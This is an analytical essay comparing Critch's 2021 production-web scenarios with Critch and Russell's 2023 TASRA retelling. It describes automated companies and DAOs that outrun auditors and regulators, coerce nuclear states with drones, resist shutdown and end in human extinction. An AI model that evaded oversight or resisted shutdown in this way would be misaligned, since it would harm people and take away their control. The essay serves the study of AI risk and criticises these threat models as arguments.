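# How Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy of AI risks restates the production-web story

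## Which two texts are being compared?

Most discussion of AI catastrophe has concerned a single, very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has spent several years on another possibility, in which many AI systems run by many companies together cause a catastrophe that none of them causes alone. His main illustration is the "production web", a group of fully automated companies that can keep producing and trading with no outside input. In the story, people benefit from the web at first, come to depend on it, and find out too late that they cannot easily stop it.

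Critch first told the production-web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post of 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-running interest in the dangers of AI. Critch and Russell (2023) told it again in *TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". The paper sorts large harms from AI into six types according to who is accountable for them. It uses the production web, labelled Story 1b, as an example of the type for which nobody in particular is accountable.

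Stuart Russell, the co-author of the second text, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked full time from 2017 to 2021 and has kept a part-time post since. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell modelled the relation between people and AI as one human facing one machine. Critch mentions conversations with Russell about the book in the 2021 post. In their 2023 paper, the two wrote that the model of one human and one machine "is not enough", because safety requires analysis at many scales of organisation.

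### The forerunner of 2020

The idea is older than either text. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, from June 2020, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 technical research directions, asking how each might help prevent human extinction and what harm it might do along the way. David Krueger was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. They wrote for AI researchers who already took some interest in extinction risk, and said explicitly that they were not trying to show that extinction was likely.

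Much of the later vocabulary comes from, or at least appears in, this report. "Alignment" was already a common word in the field. Critch and Krueger used it for the problem of getting an AI system to behave well by the values of a person, an institution or all of humanity. They treated alignment as a matter of degree, with a range between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". For the systems that worried them most, their threshold was whether humans could survive. In the 2021 post, Critch uses "aligned" more simply, to describe a system that does what its users want. The 2023 paper ties the word to the case of one system that serves one user.

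Critch and Krueger's terms for delegation are more distinctive. They describe people who rely on AI as delegating tasks to it, and they label each case by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one human relies on one AI system. Single/multi delegation involves one human and several systems, and multi/single involves several humans and one system. In multi/multi delegation, many humans rely on many AI systems that interact. A "single" human can be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

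Critch and Krueger expected that even if someone worked out how one person could safely hand important tasks to one powerful system (the single/single case), that arrangement would soon end. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups would have reason to build their own. The world would soon hold many such systems controlled by many different people, and a solution for the single/single case would not obviously cover what all of them did together. As a precedent, Critch and Krueger cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which trading algorithms that belonged to competing parties sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge. They also considered the hopeful view that people might coordinate by ordinary political means, as governments did when they banned the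 chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They did not claim to know which would happen, only that it was wise to prepare for the worse case.

ARCHES also contains the basic structure of the 2023 taxonomy. Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of humans could stop it. They then ask how anyone could deploy a prepotent technology that humans cannot survive, and they sort the possible answers with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that they call exhaustive. The first question is whether a single development team was primarily responsible for the technology. If there was, the remaining questions concern what the team failed to recognise about its own system and whether it allowed the deployment voluntarily.

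Critch and Russell's 2023 tree has the same structure as the 2020 one. Its first question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, and the later questions concern what the creators expected and intended. But while the 2020 tree covered only extinction, the 2023 tree covers any "societal-scale" harm, which means harm to a whole society, or harm to individuals and groups that is widespread enough to count as such.

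ARCHES also outlines the production web, though not by that name, under the heading "Economic displacement of humans". Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that autonomous corporations have out-competed and replaced all human institutions. Idealistic people might set up the early ones to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient, and later ones might supply the rest with raw materials from mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, people would lose the leverage that trade gives them. The economy's waste and its use of resources would then endanger them by default, since machines can operate in conditions that humans cannot survive. Because nobody in particular would have decided to build such an economy, Critch and Krueger place it in the branch of their tree with no responsible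 team. Story 1b is in the corresponding branch of the 2023 tree.

### The post and its readers

ARCHES describes its machine economy in a few paragraphs, with no characters and hardly any sequence of events. In November 2020, Critch published a forum post on which areas of AI research matter for preventing extinction. He later remarked that the post had stressed the importance of many parties and many systems "but without concrete extinction scenarios". The 2021 post described several such scenarios.

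Critch opens the 2021 post by saying it is for researchers and institutions who think about existential risk from AI, "especially AI researchers". He assumes they know the field, so he uses "x-risk" for existential risk without explaining it and discusses other writers' scenarios as he would with colleagues. The post reached that audience. One reviewer on the forum wrote that he had made every person he had mentored on alignment study it, although he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Another replied that it drew attention to the wrong problems.

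Critch explains "multipolar", which he calls jargon of AI futurology. A multipolar scenario has several AI-enabled superpowers and a unipolar scenario has one. "Take-off" is the forum's word for the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world, and people who use it argue over whether that period will be slow or fast. Critch combines the two distinctions in a four-cell table. He marks both unipolar cells "not this post" and divides his stories between the other two. Automation spreads through the economy over years in the slow stories, while a war or a whole automated economy takes shape much sooner in the fast ones.

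He then asks readers to focus on what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, rather than on speed. These processes tend to run their course no matter which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

### The paper and its readers

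The audience for such stories grew greatly between the two texts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months. In a June 2023 article for Global News, Mannie (2023) observed that a year earlier most people had never heard of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It asked the world to put the danger of extinction from AI on a level with other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Russell among the notable signatories, along with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of leading AI laboratories. The phrase "societal-scale risks" reappears in the title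 of Critch and Russell's paper.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said publicly that he did not see how AI was supposed to cause extinction, and asked whom he should talk to. One of the people he talked to was Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who had signed the statement. The two then made a video calling for concrete accounts of the harm AI could do, including extinction.

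The paper was partly an answer to them, as Critch (2023) wrote when he announced it on 13 June on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for more technical discussion. (The version now in circulation is dated 16 June, so it is presumably a revision.) He hoped the paper would "make a good case to the world" for finding risks by logically exhaustive argument, a method he thought people outside the forum often did not value. He was therefore promoting the method more than any one story.

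The opening pages fit this aim. Critch and Russell begin with the extinction statement and a promise by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak to work together on AI safety. They then cite Xi Jinping's call for controllable AI, the European Union's proposed AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. They compare their decision tree to fault tree analysis, which safety engineers have used since the 1960s to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. They drop the earlier talk of take-offs and multipolar worlds. The paper reached at least some scholars who did not know the forum's debates, or did not need to. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing classifications of AI risk, includes it as a preprint that the reviewers found by systematic search.

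### How closely the texts are related

The 2023 paper, *TASRA*, does not mention that the production web had a history. Its reference list omits the 2021 post, ARCHES, and the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Critch had credited in 2021 with the term "ascended economy" for much the same thing. Critch and Russell introduce the delegation terms without a source, and only for three of the four cases, since single/multi has no heading.

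Critch and Russell give no reason for the omission. Their reference list includes four works that Critch wrote or co-wrote, so they were not avoiding self-citation. It also includes an Alignment Forum post by another researcher, a blog post by Bengio and the untitled video by Bengio and Ng, so they were not excluding informal sources. One speculative explanation is that they thought a fresh start would serve a new audience better. The omission makes the scenario look newer than it is. Someone who first read it in June 2023 could easily take it for a response to ChatGPT, but Critch had written the full story twenty months before ChatGPT came out and outlined it nearly a year before that.

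There is still no reasonable doubt that Story 1b descends from the 2021 post, because at least four sentences match word for word. One is the opening, in which AI researchers publish "an exciting new algorithm for combining natural language processing and planning capabilities". In another, software tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes even chief executives. In a third, board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", and in a fourth, the companies no longer need to appease people. Other sentences differ by a word or two. For example, "negotiations" in 2021 becomes "business-to-business negotiations" in 2023.

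The 2021 post and the 2023 paper both use the label 1b, but for different versions of the production-web story. In the post's version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. The paper's Story 1b follows the order of the post's version 1a, in which managers go first. It may also draw on the post's later versions because, like them, it omits "interpersonal dynamics", which version 1a lists with cash flows and workflows among the things the software analyses. The paper's Story 1a, about an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested, has no counterpart in the post.

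When Critch announced the paper, he wrote that many of the ideas "will not be new to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum" and picked out the production web as one of the highlights, but he did not mention the earlier post by name. He was more explicit about the connection in an October 2024 essay, where he describes the danger that people will gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He names both the paper with Russell and the LessWrong post as places where he had already written about this danger.

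## What happens in the 2021 stories?

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains four versions of the production-web story, labelled 1a to 1d, and two very short stories about war. All four production-web versions end the same way, and most of the text of 1b and 1c repeats 1a word for word. Critch repeats it deliberately, because his argument depends on how little the ending changes when different people and machines carry out the steps.

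### Version 1a: managers go first

The story begins when competing technology companies use the new algorithm for language and planning to build "management assistants", programs that study how a company's money, work and messages flow and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle some conflicts between people. They soon automate most of their own jobs.

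As the software spreads, companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, which puts pressure on the rest to automate too. A company that has automated nearly everything can close deals faster than its rivals, handle more at once and negotiate more creatively. Presumably it gains most from equally fast partners, a point Critch and Russell made explicit in 2023.

Largely automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. A new kind of manufacturer joins them. Its robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these industries supply roughly what a factory needs to build another factory, and the companies now form a production web. One of them develops an "engineer assistant", which writes software and can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years,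 most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its own industry. The company's true objective is encoded in a large network of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret. Developers tuned those parameters for good business results during the early boom. For a long time, people have little reason to worry about the difference between the described objective and the true one, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices.

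Human oversight then gradually fails. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail that ordinary money leaves, and regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. The boards of directors do not know whose interests their companies serve. Antitrust cases do not help either, because courts use the "consumer welfare standard", under which they judge a company mainly by whether it harms consumers, for instance by raising prices. These companies have made almost everything cheaper, so a lawyer would struggle to show harm.

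Eventually everyone recognises that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. Because the companies no longer have to keep people content, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

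Critch describes this last stage in only a few sentences, though it probably needs the most explanation. A manager's reasons for handing work over to software are easy to understand, but it is harder to see which decision ruins the water supply, or why the owners of the company responsible could not forbid it. Several commenters pressed him on this.

### Three more versions

In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. The new algorithm writes code from instructions in ordinary language, and engineers use it to automate their own work, at some companies up to and including the chief technology officer's. Some companies also use it to build automated negotiators, which bring in more deals. Later, a company in the web develops a "manager assistant" that chooses what to build next and directs the coding software. Critch prints this version as a marked-up copy of 1a, with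 deletions struck through and additions in bold, so readers can see how few words he had to change.

In version 1c, managers are again automated first, but the banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and the web's companies increasingly bank with them. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies and their banks spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut down the web and return to more human-centred production, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

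In 1c, regulators demand better reporting but still fail, because countries compete for business much as companies do. This addresses the objection that better reporting would solve the problem in 1a by letting regulators see what is happening. Critch has to assume that the major countries never agree on common rules, and he does not explain why they wouldn't.

Version 1d moves much faster, and its main actors are "decentralized autonomous organizations", or DAOs. A DAO is an organisation run by software according to fixed rules, usually on a blockchain, without ordinary managers. On Day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency called GasCoin. CoinMart wants people to trade in GasCoin to raise its value, so it gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build DAOs that search the web for potentially profitable business relationships,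 introduce the parties by email and take a cut of the profits. There are five DAOs after a month and dozens after two.

The DAOs then buy computing power from human companies to get better at bargaining. By Day 90, many of them can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can work out private information from public clues. Many also start their own AI research programmes. Some run anonymous news sites, which leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By Day 150, DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company.

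In the second half of the year, a wealthy DAO buys control of many large real-estate companies and starts building free solar-powered homes, and robotic farms to feed people. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, replaces them with robots as more become available, and by the end of the year is building 100,000 houses a day. Many homeowners, who might have objected to falling house prices, receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. Most people are delighted, and a number of religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. Some officials are worried, but governments move more slowly than they would against a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

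At the beginning of the second year, a DAO gets every nuclear-armed state to agree to give up its weapons, after lethal drones have visited some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out of resources, one would become about 60 million in ten days. To avoid conflict, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into sectors, and each fortifies its own. People understand the danger over the following months, when they can no longer do anything about it. Critch gives no date for the extinction, but humans have apparently lost control by the end of the second year.

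Of the four versions, 1d looks least like an ordinary market. Its DAOs steer public opinion and intimidate heads of state, whereas nobody threatens anyone in 1a, so a sceptic could fairly say that 1d has villains. Critch takes no position on how fast a production web could develop. He argues only that even a very fast one would plausibly involve many parties, because competition favours whichever party produces things fastest.

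### The flash wars

The war stories take up only a paragraph each. Country A develops AI that monitors foreign weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of autonomous weapons, and Country B does the same. Each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically against any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

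In the other version, people control the response. Each country has a team that watches the system's output, under public orders to retaliate with the same total force if an attack seems to be under way. The system malfunctions and misinforms a team, and everyone dies as before. The human supervisors make no difference because their orders leave them almost no room for judgment.

Critch accepts that one could call both wars accidents and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But the malfunction is deadly only because the two countries deter large threats with large threats, distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. He notes that others might call this a "structural risk", one that comes from the relationship between the parties. A slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in, though he does not think slowness guarantees safety. He imagines a world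 war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to hunt the other's citizens, until nobody is left on either side.

Another reason he includes fast stories is that machines make more of the decisions in them, so a computer scientist can specify more of what happens in technical terms. He suggests that the easiest way for some researchers to prevent a slow catastrophe might be to study the fast one first, then see what changes when people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

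### The process behind the stories

Each story follows what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, like the group's walk to the restaurant. The walk is robust because it continues even if one person wanders off, and agent-agnostic because different people can lead it. Critch adds that to keep one person away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave the group.

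He suspects that the same is true of some routes to extinction. Aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not be enough to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. By "structure" he means the conditions under which the parties deal with one another, so he treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. He also borrows the sociologists' idea of a "field", a social arena in which researchers explain people's behavior more by their surroundings than by free choice or chance.

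Critch recommends against reading the post as if the process were an agent with a will of its own. For readers who insist on seeing it that way, he informally defines a RAAP as an agent that runs on several "host" agents, cuts across the boundaries between them, and tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them.

Critch reasons that if a process is hard to divert, some kind of control loop probably keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold, whatever let the cold in. In the production-web stories, the loop is competitive pressure, which replaces slower methods of production, including human labor, with faster ones. It does not matter whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Machines also end up managing the money whether the banks automate themselves or automated rivals replace them. Critch thinks that someone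 who has found the loop can predict the general result, or try to change it, without knowing the details in advance.

The control loop also explains why action against a single company would achieve little. If a government closed the first company to automate its management, competitors would take over its business, because people would still want cheap goods and the competitors would still gain by automating. A company that kept human managers on principle would lose business in the same way, as would one that used better-aligned software, if the extra care made it slower.

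Critch wrote the same ending for all four stories, so they do not prove that the process is robust. That claim depends on how strong the competitive pressure really is. Critch comes close to saying this when he tells readers that if they find the stories fairly easy to imagine, it is probably because the background market forces seem realistic to them. One reviewer on the forum did not find those forces realistic enough, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist.

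Robust processes can also be useful. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he sees as a robust process that would protect society. He also admires "high-reliability organizations", the social science term for organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. He thinks AI developers could learn something about safety from their routines and control loops.

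### Two explanations of one disaster

Critch gives two causal explanations, or "attributions", of what would have happened if version 1a, 1b or 1c came true. In the agent-focused explanation, humanity died from the combined behaviour of many agents. Each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, humanity died because competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded humans from control of the world, and eventually from existence.

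He does not ask readers to choose. Chemistry and biology both describe the human body, he points out, and they do not contradict each other. The practical difference is in what each explanation suggests doing:

| Explanation | What caused the extinction | What one might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-focused | Many agents acting together, none of them primarily responsible | Make sure that every agent has a strong enough preference against the marginalisation and extinction of humans |
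| Agent-agnostic | Competitive pressure that gradually excluded humans | Reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for the parties to interact |

Critch calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary", but the agent-agnostic one is much less developed. He says people still need to work out what a "tolerable level" of competition would be in any given industry, and what evidence would convince the companies and others involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. He doesn't answer these questions in the post, arguing that people can recognise a problem before anyone knows how to solve it. That is a fair defence of the stories, but it leaves readers with only a vague idea of what a less competitive economy would look like or who would set it up.

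The distinction matters for the later paper. Critch and Russell define the class that contains Story 1b by the fact that no institution is primarily responsible, which is close to the agent-focused explanation. They also say that humans handed over control because of competitive pressure, which is the agent-agnostic explanation.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the RAAP concept, explained "agent-agnostic" in more economic terms. Commenting under the post as tkgilbert, he said the word applies when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand a multipolar failure, he would therefore ask about the market as a whole, including whether it has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulators. One firm's actions would not be enough to explain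 it.

Gilbert thought the most likely path to such a failure was some form of market failure, and that governments might need new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. This suggestion is relevant to version 1a, in which the existing grounds fail because prices are so low. It is also more specific than anything in the post about what a government could do, although new antitrust grounds alone would not stop countries from undercutting one another as they do in 1c.

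### Where the idea came from

Critch lists many forerunners, including earlier work on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety standards and Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which popularised the idea of "tightly coupled" systems. He says people often patch problems in a tightly coupled system by adding more tight couplings, which makes building such systems a robust process in itself. He also notes that the self-copying factories of 1d closely resemble those in Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac*.

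The closest forerunner is Scott Alexander's "ascended economy". Alexander first used the phrase in a review of Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of emulated human minds. Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, quotes Alexander's fear that such minds would become "cogs in the Ascended Economy". When readers questioned the idea, Alexander expanded on it in *Ascended Economy?* (2016).

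His main example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and parents drive the cars to their children's football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, and each replacement is a sensible way to raise profits. Next, an algorithm-controlled investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. If the same thing happens everywhere, the economy can keep growing, and perhaps spread into space, without serving any human purpose.

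Alexander himself saw a difficulty with this. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve human demand. A closed loop is possible in principle: one company could turn steel into mining robots, another could use the robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever. But he could not see why anyone would pay to set up such a loop, and thought it would have to arise by accident. Companies' aims might also drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final customer, and each is slightly out of line with the one it supplies, the mine's aims could end up very far from anything the customer wants.

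Critch's stories give the companies a motive that was missing from Alexander's loop. In version 1a, the companies automate to keep up with their rivals and trade with whoever is quickest. A closed economy forms as an unintended by-product while they are still selling cheap goods to people. This explains fairly well how the web becomes able to run without humans, but less well why the companies keep producing after they have stopped serving any customer or owner. To explain that, Critch falls back on objectives that nobody can read.

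The researchers Turchin and Denkenberger had already described an ascended economy as something that market forces create without any agent behind it. Critch says his concept adds that the agents are to some degree interchangeable.

Critch's descriptions of the production web had reminded more than one of his peers of Alexander's earlier essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), but he mentions it separately because he considers it less directly connected to existential risk from AI. The essay collects situations in which competition makes everyone worse off, and takes its title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, quotes its central question, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, an ancient demon. Alexander, who did not mean this literally, thought that imagining the system as an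 agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one, but Critch expected the same device to confuse his readers.

Alexander did not expect an ascended economy because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around such systems. He took the idea more seriously for a world where machines reach human ability without suddenly leaping beyond it, which is roughly the setting of Critch's slow stories.

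## What changed when the story was retold?

Critch and Russell put another story, Story 1a, before the production web. In it, employers and police both use an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some of them steal to get by, and their arrests make it even harder for them to find jobs. One part of humanity loses economic and legal power, though nobody set out to take it away. Critch and Russell then claim that the same could happen to all of humanity, and illustrate this with the production web, now Story 1b.

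The retold story starts as version 1a did in 2021, with the language-and-planning algorithm and the management assistants. One company soon adds an engineer assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than a person. Companies gradually replace their workers, mostly with generous severance pay, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country because goods and services cost less. Some companies keep their human workers on principle, but they cannot match their competitors' prices. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

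The production web forms only then. Its companies sell cheap products to the rest of the world but need nothing from it. At some point the web starts to do more harm than good, but so gradually that people find it hard to act together. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. As farmland, water, oxygen and the climate deteriorate, humanity has to decide when and how to physically shut the web down. In the best case it succeeds but suffers decades of hardship, and in the worst it fights the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence.

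Much of the wording comes from version 1a, so the changes are easy to miss unless one reads the two side by side:

| Passage | Version 1a (2021) | Story 1b (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | An algorithm combines language processing with planning | The same sentence |
| Management assistants | They recommend more profitable decisions and settle some staff conflicts | They recommend profitable decisions that also bring managers good publicity and contacts |
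| Engineer assistant | A company in the web develops it | A company develops it before the web exists |
| Full automation | Most companies in the web replace all their workers | Almost all companies automate fully or close, before the web forms |
| Benefits to people | Very cheap goods | Cheap goods, and a better quality of life in almost every country |
| Industries in the web | Materials, real estate, construction, utilities, precision manufacturing | The same, plus freight and logistics |
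| Companies' objective | Loosely, "maximizing production" in their own industry | A mix of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned from business leaders |
| Turning point | None marked | An "inflection point" that people in the story can hardly perceive |
| Audits | They fail because digital currencies leave no paper trail | They fail for lack of a readable paper trail, with no mention of currencies |
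| Antitrust law | Low prices make harm hard to prove | Absent |
| Boards of directors | They cannot tell whether companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity" | The same |
| Realisation | Everyone recognises the conflict of objectives too late | Almost the same sentence |
| Damage | Farmland, water and oxygen gradually run out | The same resources run out, and the climate suffers, "at an alarming rate" |
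| Ending | Extinction | A costly shutdown, military conflict or extinction |
| Commentary | Three more versions and the RAAP concept | A four-step summary |

Critch did not explain these revisions in the paper or in his announcement of it, so any account of the reasons is an inference.

### Automation comes first

In version 1a, management software spreads through nearly every industry, but Critch describes only companies in the web as replacing all their workers. In Story 1b, almost every company replaces all its workers, and the web forms afterwards. The new order makes it easier to see why nobody stops the process early, because living standards have already risen by the time the web appears. Anyone who wants to halt automation has to argue against something that has made most people better off.

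The closure of human-run companies in Story 1b also makes the later shutdown more harmful. People have hardly any such companies to go back to, which is presumably why even a successful shutdown leads to decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

The retold story relies on a much larger assumption about technology. When they introduce their diagram of the web, Critch and Russell argue only that "a few industries" could form a closed loop if AI fully automated them. But in Story 1b, machines can do almost any job in any industry. Someone who doubts this will happen could reject Story 1b and still find version 1a believable.

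The retelling also raises the question of what people live on once nearly every employer has automated, which version 1a mostly avoided. Severance pay is "sometimes enough for a full retirement", so presumably it often isn't. If people live on dividends or tax-funded benefits, then owners or governments still have some influence over the companies. If they have no income, their quality of life should collapse well before the turning point, however cheap goods become, so falling prices alone cannot explain why life keeps getting better in the story.

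Competition is harsher in the retelling. In the 2021 post, companies that keep human decision-makers only "begin to fall behind", whereas in the 2023 paper, companies that keep human workers lose on price and almost all of them close. A forum reviewer of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time. Critch and Russell do not answer this objection, and they state the disputed assumption more strongly than Critch did in 2021.

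Some smaller edits improve the story. Managers now get good publicity and useful contacts from the software, so it is less puzzling that they install a program that ends up doing their jobs. Adding freight and logistics fills a gap, since somebody has to carry the ore to the factory. The word "conglomerate" is less helpful, because in business it usually means many companies under one parent. Critch and Russell use it for the group of companies in the web and presumably mean something looser, since a parent company would be an obvious party to hold responsible and the story is meant to have no such party.

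### What the companies want

In version 1a, Critch loosely described each company as maximising production, then added that its true objective was a network of parameters that nobody could read. Critch and Russell drop that contrast. Their companies pursue profitability, size, market share and social status, and the software encodes those aims in the network. People still cannot inspect the network, but they could make a fair guess at its contents by watching how executives behave.

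This change makes the danger more familiar. A company trying to outgrow its rivals seems normal, while one that makes as much steel as it can, whether or not anyone wants it, seems strange and might lead people to ask who built it that way. The software learned the aim of outgrowing rivals from people, and nobody would have had much reason to correct it during the early boom, when it mostly led to cheaper goods.

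The 2021 stories give little reason for the companies to keep going once they no longer serve customers or owners, and the new aims also help with this. Size and market share have no natural stopping point, and a company can pursue both while trading only with other companies in the web. Market share is also relative, so one company can gain it only if another loses it. Competition was a pressure on the companies in 2021, but in 2023 it is partly built into their aims, so they might go on competing even if the pressure eased. Critch and Russell do not draw this conclusion, but if it is right, it weakens the case for Critch's 2021 suggestion of reducing competition to a tolerable level.

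Social status fits less well. A business leader's status depends on what other people think, so a company that pursued it faithfully would have some reason to keep people alive and on good terms. Business leaders also care about their children and about staying out of prison. Software that inferred their objectives accurately would presumably learn some of these concerns too, and Critch and Russell don't explain why it learned only the four aims on their list. This omission affects whether the change answers critics who thought the companies in the 2021 version were simply misaligned.

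The rewriting is also incomplete. Late in Story 1b, the companies no longer need to appease people "in pursuing their production objectives". The phrase is left over from the 2021 version, in which production was the objective.

Russell may well have suggested the new objective. He has worked on machines that infer what people want from how they behave, and later in the paper he and Critch describe one that remains uncertain about its user's preferences and keeps learning about them. The companies in Story 1b also learn from human behaviour, but they learn from executives and then use what they learn to run everyone's economy. In the 2021 post, Critch reported Russell's view that a technological society as a whole must learn human preferences to stay good for people. Story 1b could depict a society that learned them from too few people, though neither Critch nor Russell describes it that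 way.

### A turning point without a cause

In Story 1a, the companies' objectives are wrong from the beginning, and people find out late. Partway through Story 1b, the narrator interrupts to announce an "inflection point", after which the web is "a harmful rather than helpful presence". In this version, the web helps people at first, so their early enthusiasm is reasonable.

Most of the rest of the story describes what people know rather than what changed: auditors cannot follow the companies' activities, boards are unsure, and finally everyone is sure. Critch and Russell come closest to giving a cause after the story, where they write that the companies in a closed web had no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, "and eventually became harmful". This explains why nothing prevented the harm but not what produced it, since a company with no reason to protect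 a river may also have no reason to poison it.

Critch and Russell's best answer comes before the story, in a comparison with algal blooms. Algae take energy from the sun and materials from the sea without human involvement, and they sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers and other sea life. The algae gain nothing from this harm, which is a side effect of living on a large scale. An automated economy could be dangerous in the same way. This explains the last stage better than Critch's 2021 post did, although the size of the side effects remains uncertain.

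Three further comparisons cover other stages of the story. Some colonies started out dependent on a home country and later became strong enough to revolt. People created the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. Some ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. Critch and Russell use the ants to show how dependence could make a harmful technology hard to give up, and this comparison works fairly well. The colonies are less convincing, since colonists were people with interests of their own from the start. The oil industry shows that an industry can resist control, but its owners and lobbyists are human and profit from the resistance. Critch and Russell would still need to show that a production web without such people would resist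 as hard.

Critch and Russell also cut a useful phrase. The 2021 version described the resources that ran out as "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", which explained why the companies could carry on without them. Story 1b keeps the same three examples but drops this description. It also adds climate damage, which is less one-sided because floods and storms would presumably harm factories and power lines as well as people.

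### How regulators fail

The digital currencies in version 1a explained why auditors had no records to follow. Story 1b has no readable records either, but Critch and Russell do not say why. The missing explanation matters little to the story, because in version 1c the banks automate themselves and the regulators fall behind anyway. Critch wrote in the 2021 post that "it doesn't matter how or when" this happens, as long as it happens eventually. By his argument the currencies were incidental, which may be why he dropped them.

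The argument about antitrust law is a greater loss, because it showed how a law could fail while working as intended. Critch and Russell may have thought that an American legal standard would mean little to an international audience. Story 1a includes a comparable failure, in which courts try to ban the arrest predictor on privacy grounds but struggle because the information is public. That example also shows a law that does not fit the harm, but it is not in the story where all of humanity is at risk.

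Another detail looks like a remnant of version 1c, in which countries loosen their rules to attract business. In Story 1b, leaders in "more conservative jurisdictions" struggle to keep track of the companies, and the wording suggests that leaders elsewhere do not try very hard. Competition between countries does not come up again in the story, but it does in the analysis, where Critch and Russell warn that European and Californian privacy laws may only decide "where harmful algorithms operate", rather than whether they operate at all.

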